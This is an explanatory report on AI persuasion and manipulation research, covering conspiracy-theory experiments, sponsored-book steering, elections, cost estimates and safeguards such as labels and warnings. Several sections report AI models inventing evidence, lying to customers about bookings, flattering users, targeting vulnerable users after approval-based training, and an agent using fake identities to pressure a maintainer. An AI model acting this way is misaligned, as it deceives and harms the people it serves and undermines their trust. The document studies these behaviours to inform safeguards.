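| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
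| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

The researchers allowed the models to lie, except when they told GPT-4o to be accurate. GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at refuting them, so people had no general tendency to resist the false side. Removing its safeguards made little difference, because the standard version already followed its instructions in 97% of conversations.

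One participant thought it 49% likely that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, that rose to 99%. A second conversation, in which GPT-4o corrected the false claims, brought it down to 10%. Corrections generally worked well, leaving people believing less in the theory than they had at the start. But the researchers delivered them immediately, while people were still in the experiment. People misled outside an experiment are unlikely to be corrected so quickly.

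The two directions did differ in some ways. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. In the last experiment, people also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory made them much less willing to share a post supporting it. Arguments for a theory changed beliefs but had little effect on sharing. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they start to believe.

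The instruction to be accurate cut the AI's success in promoting conspiracies by about 60%, for two reasons. In 14.8% of those conversations, GPT-4o no longer argued for the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. If belief rose by about 7.9 points in the rest, the overall result would be

0.852 × 7.9 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.6.

By this rough calculation, about four of the seven points lost came from weaker arguments and the other three from conversations where the model switched sides.

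But accuracy didn't prevent manipulation altogether. Even in the first two experiments, belief rose by about 11 points in the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. As with the railway problem, fact-checkers can do little about it because there is no false sentence to correct.

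Participants' opinions of the AI gave them little protection, because a good impression of it didn't guarantee that it was honest. In the first two experiments, they rated its arguments as stronger and more informative when it was promoting a conspiracy theory. A pooled analysis of all four experiments suggests the opposite, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the exception among the newer models. When told to promote a theory, it argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average, and only 3.6% of the model's claims were false, compared with 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82.1% for Grok 4 and 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. So developers can build a capable model that mostly won't promote the theory, but three of the four leading models in the experiment would.

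### Steering a purchase

Many companies would like to persuade people to buy a particular product. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of ebooks to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The software randomly chose a fifth of the displayed books to treat as sponsored.

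| How readers chose | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified what was promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting the sponsored books first increased their sales only a little, and switching from a search page to a chatbot added little more. Sales rose much more when the chatbot was instructed to persuade. It described sponsored books at greater length and more warmly, but success was more closely associated with how it treated the other books. It raised doubts and warnings about them or described them in flat, unappealing terms. It seldom lied outright. Because the models chose their own tactics, we can't be sure which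 tactics caused the sales, though disparaging the competing books is a plausible explanation.

The detection figures are low mainly because people didn't suspect anything. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but these people were usually right about which books it favoured:

22.3% × 80.1% ≈ 17.9%.

The results with labels raise a difficulty for the hidden-influence account. With a warning at the start and a label on every sponsored book, the influence was no longer hidden in the usual sense, but more than half of the readers still chose a sponsored book. The chatbot also used almost the same tactics as it did without labels. If the unlabelled version was manipulation, it is odd to say that a label turned it into honest persuasion. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to what the chatbot was telling them.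 The labels may still have helped somewhat, because although the 5.7-point drop wasn't statistically significant, its 95% interval runs from roughly a 12-point drop to a 1-point rise.

The harm in this experiment was small. The chatbot promoted books from among the five closest matches to the reader's request, so most readers probably got something they would enjoy. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, between 30% and 39% of readers kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books had been sponsored, about 5% of readers who used the persuasive chatbots gave up a book they had kept. It is also much easier to change someone's choice between two similar novels than their choice of mortgage. But a bank could give its chatbot the same instructions, and a customer who chose the wrong mortgage would lose far more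 than the price of a book.

### How training on approval can reward manipulation

In all these experiments, a person told the AI what to achieve. Premise 4 also covers manipulation that nobody asked for, and the best-understood way for it to arise is training on users' approval. A developer collects users' thumbs up and thumbs down, trains the model towards the replies they approved of, and repeats this with the updated model. This can do harm because some users approve of replies that aren't good for them, such as flattery or a lie they haven't discovered yet, and the training reinforces those replies along with the rest.

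The model doesn't have to treat everyone alike. Suppose that 2% of users reward encouragement of their bad habits while the other 98% dislike it. Honest advice wins approval from 80% of the majority but only 30% of the minority. Encouragement wins it from 40% of the majority and 90% of the minority. The average approval is then

- honest advice for everyone: 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 30% = 79.0%
- encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 40% + 0.02 × 90% = 41.0%
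- honest advice for the majority, encouragement for the minority: 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 90% = 80.2%.

The last policy scores highest, but only 1.2 points above honesty. Training favours any available improvement, however small, and this one requires the model to identify who is vulnerable.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training a model on user approval can teach it to manipulate users. The researchers took the version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which had already had safety training, and trained it further on approval from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users in a therapy setting to take drugs or steal if they seemed to want to. When a booking tool failed, it told customers that their tickets were booked. When only 2% of the therapy users rewarded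 bad advice, the model learned to give it to them and behave properly with almost everyone else. It identified them from hints in their background, even when the descriptions didn't mention that they were gullible.

Williams and colleagues tried two obvious remedies, and neither fully worked. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the total, but the harmful behaviour barely declined. The model's scores on some standard tests improved, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was getting better. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about tickets and instead began to talk customers out of travelling, asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Customers may never realise that such a remark was an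 excuse, whereas they would discover at the airport that a ticket didn't exist.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues wrote some of the situations so that bad advice would be rewarded. They acknowledge that the rewards in one setting were unrealistic. The models were small by today's standards, although the same behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion connections. The study is strong evidence that the mechanism works, but we can't infer much from it about how often this happens in products that people use.

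### Flattery and long goodbyes

At least one well-known case occurred in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which had weakened the training that kept sycophancy in check. The flattery could arise without anyone at OpenAI intending it. Users noticed within days because it was crude, and a milder version might have lasted much longer.

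Sycophancy isn't always manipulation. A model that agrees with a user's politics may have learned only that people who ask questions in a certain way tend to like certain answers. On the process-based account, sycophancy becomes manipulative when it interferes with a decision, as when the tutor lets a student believe that a weak essay will pass. The harm from many small acts of flattery can also accumulate. An entrepreneur whose assistant praises every draft of a bad business plan may lose her savings even though no single piece of advice looked dangerous.

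Companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, have a more direct interest in keeping people talking. Some try to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, for example by asking why they are leaving already or hinting that the companion will be lonely. Users can see what the app is doing, but a lonely user may stay anyway, so the hidden-influence account handles this case badly too. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that keeping people on a platform when they want to leave harms them even if all they miss each time is doing a load of laundry, because over time they can lose years.

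Outsiders usually can't tell why an app pressures users to stay. The company may have instructed the model to delay goodbyes, or rewarded it in training for longer conversations. The model may also be imitating possessive lovers in its training text. The user feels the same pressure in each case, but the remedy depends on the cause. A company can quickly delete an instruction, but a trained habit may remain after several attempts to remove it.

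### Persuasion in everyday conversations

If models routinely manipulated people, their replies to ordinary requests for advice should show signs of it. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, based on Reddit questions about mental health, politics, marketing and general knowledge. In most of their analysis, the models had no instructions to persuade. The researchers used another model to check for 40 persuasive techniques, and it found at least one in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of popular human answers to the same Reddit posts.

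The techniques involved make this finding less alarming. Logical appeal was by far the most common, appearing in 68.9% of replies, followed by framing in 34.3%. The list is so broad that a reply counts as persuasive if it gives a reason for its advice, and it is hard to give useful advice without reasons. Poungpeth and colleagues warn that finding a technique doesn't show that anyone would be persuaded. Reddit comments can also be very short, which leaves less room for techniques. Negative emotional appeals were more common in the human answers than in the models', and only humans made threats.

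Two of the results are more relevant to manipulation. In conversations about mental health, 53.1% of replies contained encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall. Unhappy people usually need encouragement, but a model that encourages by default may also encourage a harmful plan, as Llama learned to do. When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, the share of replies that invited people to reflect fell from about 21% to 3.7%. Asking people to think for themselves is close to the opposite of manipulation, so this drop may be a better warning sign than the total number of techniques.

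The audit therefore gives little support to the idea that today's models manipulate people in most conversations. But it could have missed some manipulation, because it simulated both sides of each conversation and because a model that behaved badly with only one user in fifty would look almost normal on average.

### Habit or purpose

The most worrying version of premise 4 is that an AI system will manipulate people for ends of its own. A model may flatter users out of habit, because flattery earned approval. But a model that flatters its user to stop them from reporting a fault has a purpose, and it will probably try something else if flattery fails.

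Carroll and colleagues discuss several ways to tell whether a system is pursuing a goal or following a habit. One draws on a proposal to define an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. To test a companion app this way, researchers could introduce users who leave sooner when the companion makes them feel guilty. A model that was trying to keep people talking would switch to jokes or cliffhangers, while one that was following a habit would go on using guilt until someone retrained it. Researchers could also remove the reason for the behaviour. A shopping assistant that still criticised rival books after the customer had paid would probably be following a habit.

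The experiments by Williams and colleagues don't pass this test, although they seem to at first. The model treated vulnerable users differently, but its training had rewarded it for doing so. The booking assistant found a new tactic when the old one stopped working, but only through further training, not by changing its plan during a conversation.

A model's written reasoning is also ambiguous evidence that it has a purpose. Williams and colleagues had one model write out its reasoning, hidden from the user, before replying. The model often planned to manipulate users, nearly always claiming this was for their own good, and sometimes misread the situation in a way that justified what training had rewarded. A person who reasoned like this would be rationalising. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produces its answer, so it can't establish that the model had a purpose.

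Agents that pursue a task over many steps offer better evidence. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that the agent it caught using fake identities was trying to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. Inventing a person has little use except as a means to something else, so habit is a less plausible explanation for it than for flattery. But to be confident, we would need to see what the agent did in many similar situations, including some where honesty would have worked just as well.

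The law may not need to settle whether AI systems really have intentions. *Manipulation and the AI Act* suggests several ways to attribute intention to a system, such as looking at what its designers, its users or the product itself were meant to achieve, or asking what effects someone could have foreseen, as courts do in negligence cases. When Williams and colleagues published their results in 2024, a company could perhaps have claimed it was surprised that training a model on approval made it flatter people. That excuse became much weaker after OpenAI had to withdraw a model that flattered its users.

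## From one conversation to public opinion

An AI can be very persuasive in a conversation and still have little influence on a country. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, use an older idea from political science to explain why. People have to receive a message before they can accept it, and most experiments test only acceptance, because the researchers pay participants to receive the message. A rough formula for a whole population is

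average shift = share of people reached × average effect on each of them × share of the effect that remains.

Opposing messages then cancel some of the result. Doubling an AI's persuasiveness doubles the average shift, but so does reaching twice as many people.

### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had discussed British policies with AI or human persuaders. Of these, 2,782 rated the same policies again five to ten months after their conversations, with a median gap of ten months.

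| | Effect straight after | Effect at follow-up | 95% interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

AI's lead over the humans shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. About a seventh of the AI's effect remained, compared with about a twentieth of the humans', though the humans' figure is uncertain and could be anywhere from zero to a quarter. The follow-up wasn't preregistered, and many people didn't return, but the return rate was about the same for those who had talked to an AI and those who had talked to a human. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect still detectable after months can't just come from participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

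The people who were asked to give to Save the Children received another £1 about four and a half months later. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it the recipients donated. That might not matter to a charity, which would already have the first donation. How long persuasion lasts matters less when a persuader needs someone to act only once and can choose when to ask.

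Earlier studies followed people for a month or two. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that the drop in conspiracy beliefs lasted at least two months. In an experiment on immigration by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot's effect on a five-point scale fell from 0.36 to 0.21 after five weeks. The effect of a video of a teacher describing his undocumented students fell from 0.35 to 0.20, so a little over half of each effect remained.

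Persuasion probably fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If the 12.9-point effect had shrunk at a constant rate, it would have halved about every 3.6 months, and 83% of it would have remained after one month. Studies that checked after about a month found considerably less remaining, although they used different subjects and models. A campaign would therefore do best to hold its conversations in the last days before a vote, when its rivals are also competing for voters' attention. Chen and colleagues note that advertising prices rise at that time for the same reason.

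### Elections in three countries

Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on real election choices and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. In the American experiment, 2,306 people said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Chatbots show promise in swaying voters, researchers find*. Each then chatted with an AI that supported one of the two. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, write that each conversation had three rounds of messages, and that the AI had instructions to be respectful, stick to facts and adapt its arguments to the voter's stated preferences.

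Support for the candidate the AI argued for rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Conversations about policy were more persuasive than conversations about personality, and the AI had more success with people who opposed the candidate than with those who already supported them. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes of conversation.

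The researchers ran similar experiments around the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that in all three countries the AI moved voters towards the candidate they liked less. Some of the effects were much larger than the American one. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that shifts of 10 points or more among opposition voters were common across this research and the related experiments in Britain. The shift was also above 10 points in Massachusetts, where the AI discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had made up their minds about Trump years earlier, while few had thought much about psychedelics.

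A three-point shift on the scale changes which candidate someone prefers only if they start within three points of the middle. If voters were spread evenly along the scale, 3% of them would be that close, but in a polarised election most people are near one end or the other, so the share would be smaller.

Vargiu and Nai compare the result with political advertising, which they estimate changes vote choices by less than one point. Their comparison relies on other research with different participants. When Chen and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot or a real campaign advert, the chatbot had no advantage.

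Voters in an election would also have more ways to avoid the AI. The participants knew it would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, but they had agreed to take part. Voters could close the chat or read something else.

### The price of a persuaded voter

The cost estimates that Hedrih reported, which favoured chatbots over traditional campaigning, come from the research by Chen and colleagues. Their 2025 preprint, whose highest figure for chatbots is $74 rather than $75, shows how they calculated them:

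cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / extra share of people persuaded.

A "persuaded voter" here is one extra person who, about a month later, supports letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge residents. In the experiment, the chatbot and the teacher's video each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and about 5 points of that increase remained a month later.

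To find out what it costs to get people to talk to a chatbot, the researchers bought adverts on Meta's platforms. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, each of which used about five cents' worth of computing. The total comes to $3.68 per conversation, or about $74 per persuaded voter if one conversation in 20 changes a vote. They also tried paying people to talk.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
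|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, advert on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, advert on Meta offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbots look cheaper mainly because of the third column. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how well the effect of a video in an experiment would carry over to a real YouTube advert. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest, because field experiments often find tiny effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. But they assumed that the chatbots would keep 100% of their effect. With the median answer instead, the advert would have a lasting effect of 0.7 points and cost

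$0.05 / 0.007 ≈ $7

per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the two assumptions differ. They also found that people who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than the paid participants did, so the chatbots' real cost is probably higher than the table shows.

However, the chatbots were weak by 2026 standards. They ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation, compared with about 1,900 for the AI that beat the debaters. Their instructions, drawn from canvassing research, were to build rapport and listen, but supplying facts worked better in later experiments. A campaign with a current model and better instructions might persuade more people for the same money.

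Finding enough people would still be difficult. The advert offering $1 reached 8,253 people, and only 73 of them (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. Chen and colleagues think this may be too high, because people are more willing to respond to a university than to other advertisers. Prolific, the cheapest source, has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for about 5,500 persuaded voters.

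In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. At $74 each, persuading 537 voters would cost about $40,000. But a campaign rarely knows in advance where the margin will be so small, and changing someone's vote for president is much harder than changing their opinion about college fees.

### An example with a million people

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 2% of a million people each have one conversation with a persuasive AI, and that it affects them as much as it did the participants in the British experiments. The average shift across the whole million is

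0.02 × 12.9 ≈ 0.26 points straight afterwards, and 0.02 × 1.9 ≈ 0.04 points after ten months.

If the topic is a presidential candidate and the effect is 3 points, the average shift starts at only 0.06 points. An opinion poll couldn't detect any of these changes.

Now suppose that half of the million talk to a chatbot every day, and that once a month it spends a whole conversation arguing for the same side of the same issue. Assume that each conversation restores the effect to 12.9 points, and that a third of it is left a month later, as in the American election experiment. The average shift is then

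0.5 × 12.9 ≈ 6.5 points just after the monthly conversation, and 0.5 × 4.3 ≈ 2.2 points just before the next.

If each conversation adds 12.9 points to what remains of the earlier shift, the total shift among users approaches 12.9 / (1 − 1/3) ≈ 19.4 points, or 9.7 across the population. If people tire of the argument and each conversation has only a tenth of its original effect, the shift never exceeds about 0.6 points. Nobody knows which scenario is closest to the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the subjects that most need research.

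Under the middle assumption, the peak shift is 25 times as large as in the first example, entirely because the AI reaches 50% of people instead of 2%. But a user who has asked for a recipe won't read a long argument about immigration, and a few slanted sentences in an answer would probably change people's views much less than a 14-minute debate. The example also assumes that every chatbot takes the same side. If half of the users had a chatbot that argued equally well for the other side, the average shift would be zero, even though many individuals would have changed their minds.

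### Campaigns and covert operations in 2026

Political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters and other members of the public, according to reports cited by Hackenburg and colleagues. The reports are a July 2026 NPR story about campaign text messages, a Convos case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, and a September 2026 Anthropic report on the misuse of AI.

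These reports are evidence of use, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't claim that any of the operations changed an election or even moved public opinion. A campaign that uses chatbots and wins might have won without them, and it would need a randomised control group to find out. American states record who voted but not whom they voted for, so a campaign can much more easily check whether its messages raised turnout than whether they changed anyone's choice.

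Text messages avoid part of the attention problem because voters don't have to click on an advert to receive them. American campaigns send billions of texts each election cycle, and earlier research found that texting can affect whether people vote. In India and Brazil, campaigns rely heavily on WhatsApp. An AI that can reply to everyone who answers removes the need for thousands of volunteers, but most people may still not answer.

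Another obstacle for covert operations is that they need accounts that look genuine, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect platforms to tighten their identity checks as AI improves. Pretending to be human also may not make an AI more persuasive. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, half of the chatbots claimed to be people, and they were no more persuasive than the ones that said they were AI. A foreign government would have a stronger reason to hide that it was paying for the conversation than to hide that it was using AI, but the experiment didn't test whether hiding the funder affects persuasion.

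### Scarce attention and old loyalties

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, accepts the experimental results but doubts that they will translate into much influence. He argues that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these limits to apply to good causes too, so a chatbot that could talk people out of smoking would struggle to find smokers willing to listen.

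Much evidence supports this. Fewer than one in a hundred people who saw an offer of a dollar had a real conversation with the chatbot, and an AI that could change opinions about psychedelics by more than ten points moved presidential preferences by only two or three. Even Hackenburg and colleagues, whose experiments are the best evidence that AI is persuasive, say that people's existing attitudes and limited attention have always made lasting changes in public opinion difficult, and that AI doesn't obviously remove either obstacle. They also cite research finding that digital content varies much more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is. One video may have a thousand viewers and another ten million, while the better of two messages is seldom even three times as persuasive as the other.

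Competition also limits persuasion. Vargiu and Nai point out that real campaigns contain many conflicting messages. If Democrats and Republicans use equally good chatbots, each side may have to pay for them just to avoid falling behind, and neither may gain votes overall.

But Simon's argument about attention applies mostly to persuaders who have to find an audience. ChatGPT, Claude and four other chatbots had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025, according to Chen and colleagues, and hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots every week, sometimes to discuss politics. The companies that run these services don't have to buy adverts to start a conversation. Scarce attention is therefore a good reason to doubt that a campaign or a foreign government will soon sway millions of people with its own chatbot, but it is much less reassuring about a company that already has millions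 of users, or a government that can tell the company what to do.

### Influence over months or years

Amodei worries about this kind of persuader. His January 2026 essay describes an AI much more powerful than today's that takes part in people's daily lives and gets to know them over months or years. He thinks it could probably brainwash "many (most?) people into any desired ideology or attitude". A dictator could use it to keep the population loyal under repression that would otherwise cause a revolt. Amodei compares this with fears that the Chinese government uses TikTok for propaganda, but considers a personal AI agent far more dangerous because it would use what it knew about each person to shape all of their opinions.

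His evidence is that people already fall in love with chatbots, or develop delusions during long conversations with them. These cases show that a chatbot can matter a great deal to some people, but not that anyone can choose what those people will believe, or that most people are equally susceptible. When a chatbot reinforces a user's belief that he has discovered a new physics, it encourages an idea he already likes, which is easier than persuading a socialist to become a monarchist.

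Existing experiments can't settle whether Amodei is right. In the largest one, personal information helped persuasion very little, but it came from short questionnaires rather than years of conversation. The effect of one conversation mostly disappears within ten months, but an AI companion used daily could keep renewing it. Users' trust might grow over that time or collapse, as it began to in the quiz when people caught Claude arguing for wrong answers.

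An autocracy would also escape some of the limits that Simon describes. It could block rival chatbots, so people would hear few opposing arguments, and require schools and offices to use the approved one, which would get it people's attention. But many autocracies have controlled newspapers and television for decades and still need secret police, which suggests that repetition and a lack of competition don't win everyone over. Amodei's prediction depends on personal, responsive propaganda being far more effective than the broadcast kind. A state might not need more effective propaganda, though. Amodei describes an AI that could read everyone's messages and list those who disagree with the government, and fear of being listed could keep people quiet without changing their minds.

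Amodei thinks that immunising people against propaganda would take an AI about as powerful as the one producing it, so citizens would be safe only if someone outside the government's control had such an AI. He wants democracies to treat domestic mass propaganda as a "bright red line" that their own governments may not cross.

### Power over what the models will argue

Of those who could do this, Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is awkward for him as the head of one. These companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but he says they could use their products to brainwash their users.

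Hackenburg and colleagues are concerned about a less extreme version, in which persuasive AI could concentrate power in two ways. Governments, big companies and rich campaigns might get the best systems and use them to replace the people they now pay to persuade others in writing. Or everyone might have access to the same systems, and power could pass to the companies that build them, because they decide which positions a model will argue for. Suppose the leading models wrote excellent arguments for building a new airport and bland ones against it. The airport's supporters would then have an advantage even though both sides had equal access to the models.

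Developers have this kind of control, since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, while other companies' models promoted them on request. Few people object to that choice. But a company could restrict arguments for regulating AI in the same way, and a user who got a weak answer might think the case for regulation was weak. A bias can also arise without anyone choosing it. In the election experiments, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, although all were told to be truthful.

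Persuasive AI could also spread power more widely. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if the technology is cheap, a small charity or a group of residents could argue as well as a large company. People might end up better informed, provided the AI's claims are true and don't come too fast to take in. They add that the right comparison is with what people would have heard otherwise, which is often a misleading advert. An AI that makes thirty claims about a new airport, four of them false, may still leave a resident better informed than a leaflet with one slogan. But if most residents ask the same AI, they will all hear the same four false claims.

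## Safeguards against manipulative AI

Through training, a developer could improve the accuracy of the AI that misled those residents. A regulator could fine a company that used it to mislead them deliberately, and the residents could learn to be warier. Wariness is probably the easiest of these safeguards to study, and researchers have run several large experiments on it.

### Labels

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested this idea in the week before the rule took effect. They had 1,500 British adults chat with a version of GPT-5.6 that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot had the same instructions for everyone, and only the on-screen notice differed.

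| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's side |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's persuasive aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no detectable difference, perhaps because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Even in the group that saw no label, at least 98% said afterwards that they had been.

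But labels also failed to make messages less persuasive in an experiment where they did tell people something new. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written it. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Support rose about one point less among people told that the author was an AI than among people told it was a human expert, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI label described the author as an "expert" AI, which may have reassured some readers.

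Some earlier studies seem to contradict this. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that people in one experiment judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. But an argument can change people's opinions even if they rate it as less persuasive, and Gallegos and colleagues measured that change directly.

### Warnings and training

The notice that worked in the British experiment told people what the chatbot was trying to do. It also quoted the chatbot's instruction to hide that aim, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the quotation. People who saw the notice argued back more and thought worse of the campaign. They kept talking to the chatbot and wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice.

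A general warning may work about as well as a more specific one. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced how much the AI changed people's views by about 48%, with a confidence interval from 37% to 60%. In the second experiment, also telling people which side the AI would take made no detectable difference. People's general trust in AI hardly changed.

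That percentage is less certain than it looks. Neither experiment had a control group that talked to the AI about something else, and the AI usually argued against the participant's starting view. Someone who happens to give an unusually extreme answer will tend to give a milder one the next time, which would look like persuasion here. A warning can't prevent this shift, so it may have removed more than half of the real persuasion. On the other hand, people who have just read a warning may be reluctant to admit that they changed their minds, which would make the warning look more effective than it was.

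Warnings have been much less useful against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real dispute from their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Those who saw the banner trusted the chatbot less than those who didn't, but they were about as sure that they had been in the right and no more willing to apologise or make amends. The results do not rule out a small benefit.

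The difference between politics and flattery makes some sense, because a warning about persuasion gives people a reason to look for counterarguments, but few people look for arguments that they are in the wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that flattery works partly by making people feel understood, a feeling the banner didn't change. They worry that warnings could give people a false sense of protection.

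Another approach is to train people before they meet a manipulator. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) recommends exposing people to weakened examples of manipulation, much as a vaccine exposes them to a weakened virus. It describes a field experiment in which researchers used YouTube's advertising slots to show about 5.4 million people 90-second videos on techniques such as scapegoating and false choices. This shows that training can reach a lot of people cheaply. But AI's persuasive advantage seems to come mostly from making many factual claims, and learning to spot scapegoating does little to help people judge dozens of statistics.

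Warnings also work only if someone displays them. A fraudster won't show victims a warning that halves the money he gets from them, and a campaign that has to disclose its instructions may describe them misleadingly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They add that people may stop noticing a warning they have seen many times.

### Changing the model

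Safeguards built into a model protect people who never see a warning. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2's refusals and an instruction to be accurate both made it harder to use AI to spread falsehoods. But a model can mislead people with true statements, and anyone can retrain an open model not to refuse.

A developer could also limit how much a model writes and how fast. Hackenburg and colleagues did this to find out why AI was beating the debaters, not to test it as a safeguard, but their results give an idea of what it might achieve. The slowed AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, who moved opinions by 9.7 points. The normal AI beat the debaters by 4.1 points, so the slowed version kept about

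9.7 / (9.7 + 4.1) ≈ 70%

of the normal effect. Such a limit would remove AI's lead over experts while leaving most of its persuasive power, and it would annoy every programmer or student who wanted a long answer quickly.

To reduce flattery, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models could ask questions that help users think through a dispute, or present other people's perspectives, instead of immediately taking the user's side. Their experiment didn't test either idea. A developer that adopted them might lose customers, since users tend to prefer a chatbot that agrees with them.

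### Testing before release

In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. A model reaches the level for manipulation if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe, large-scale harm. Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this level.

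Google based that assessment on the method in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, but there is a large gap between those experiments and the level they are supposed to detect. Researchers can't ethically cause severe harm, so participants could lose at most a bonus of a few dollars. The experiments can show whether a new model is more effective at manipulation than the last one, but someone must still judge whether the difference could cause harm on a severe scale. They also leave out voice and video, highly personalised attempts to exploit vulnerable people, and the use of a model to write propaganda for others to spread. Results in finance, health and politics didn't predict each other, so a developer can't safely test just one of them.

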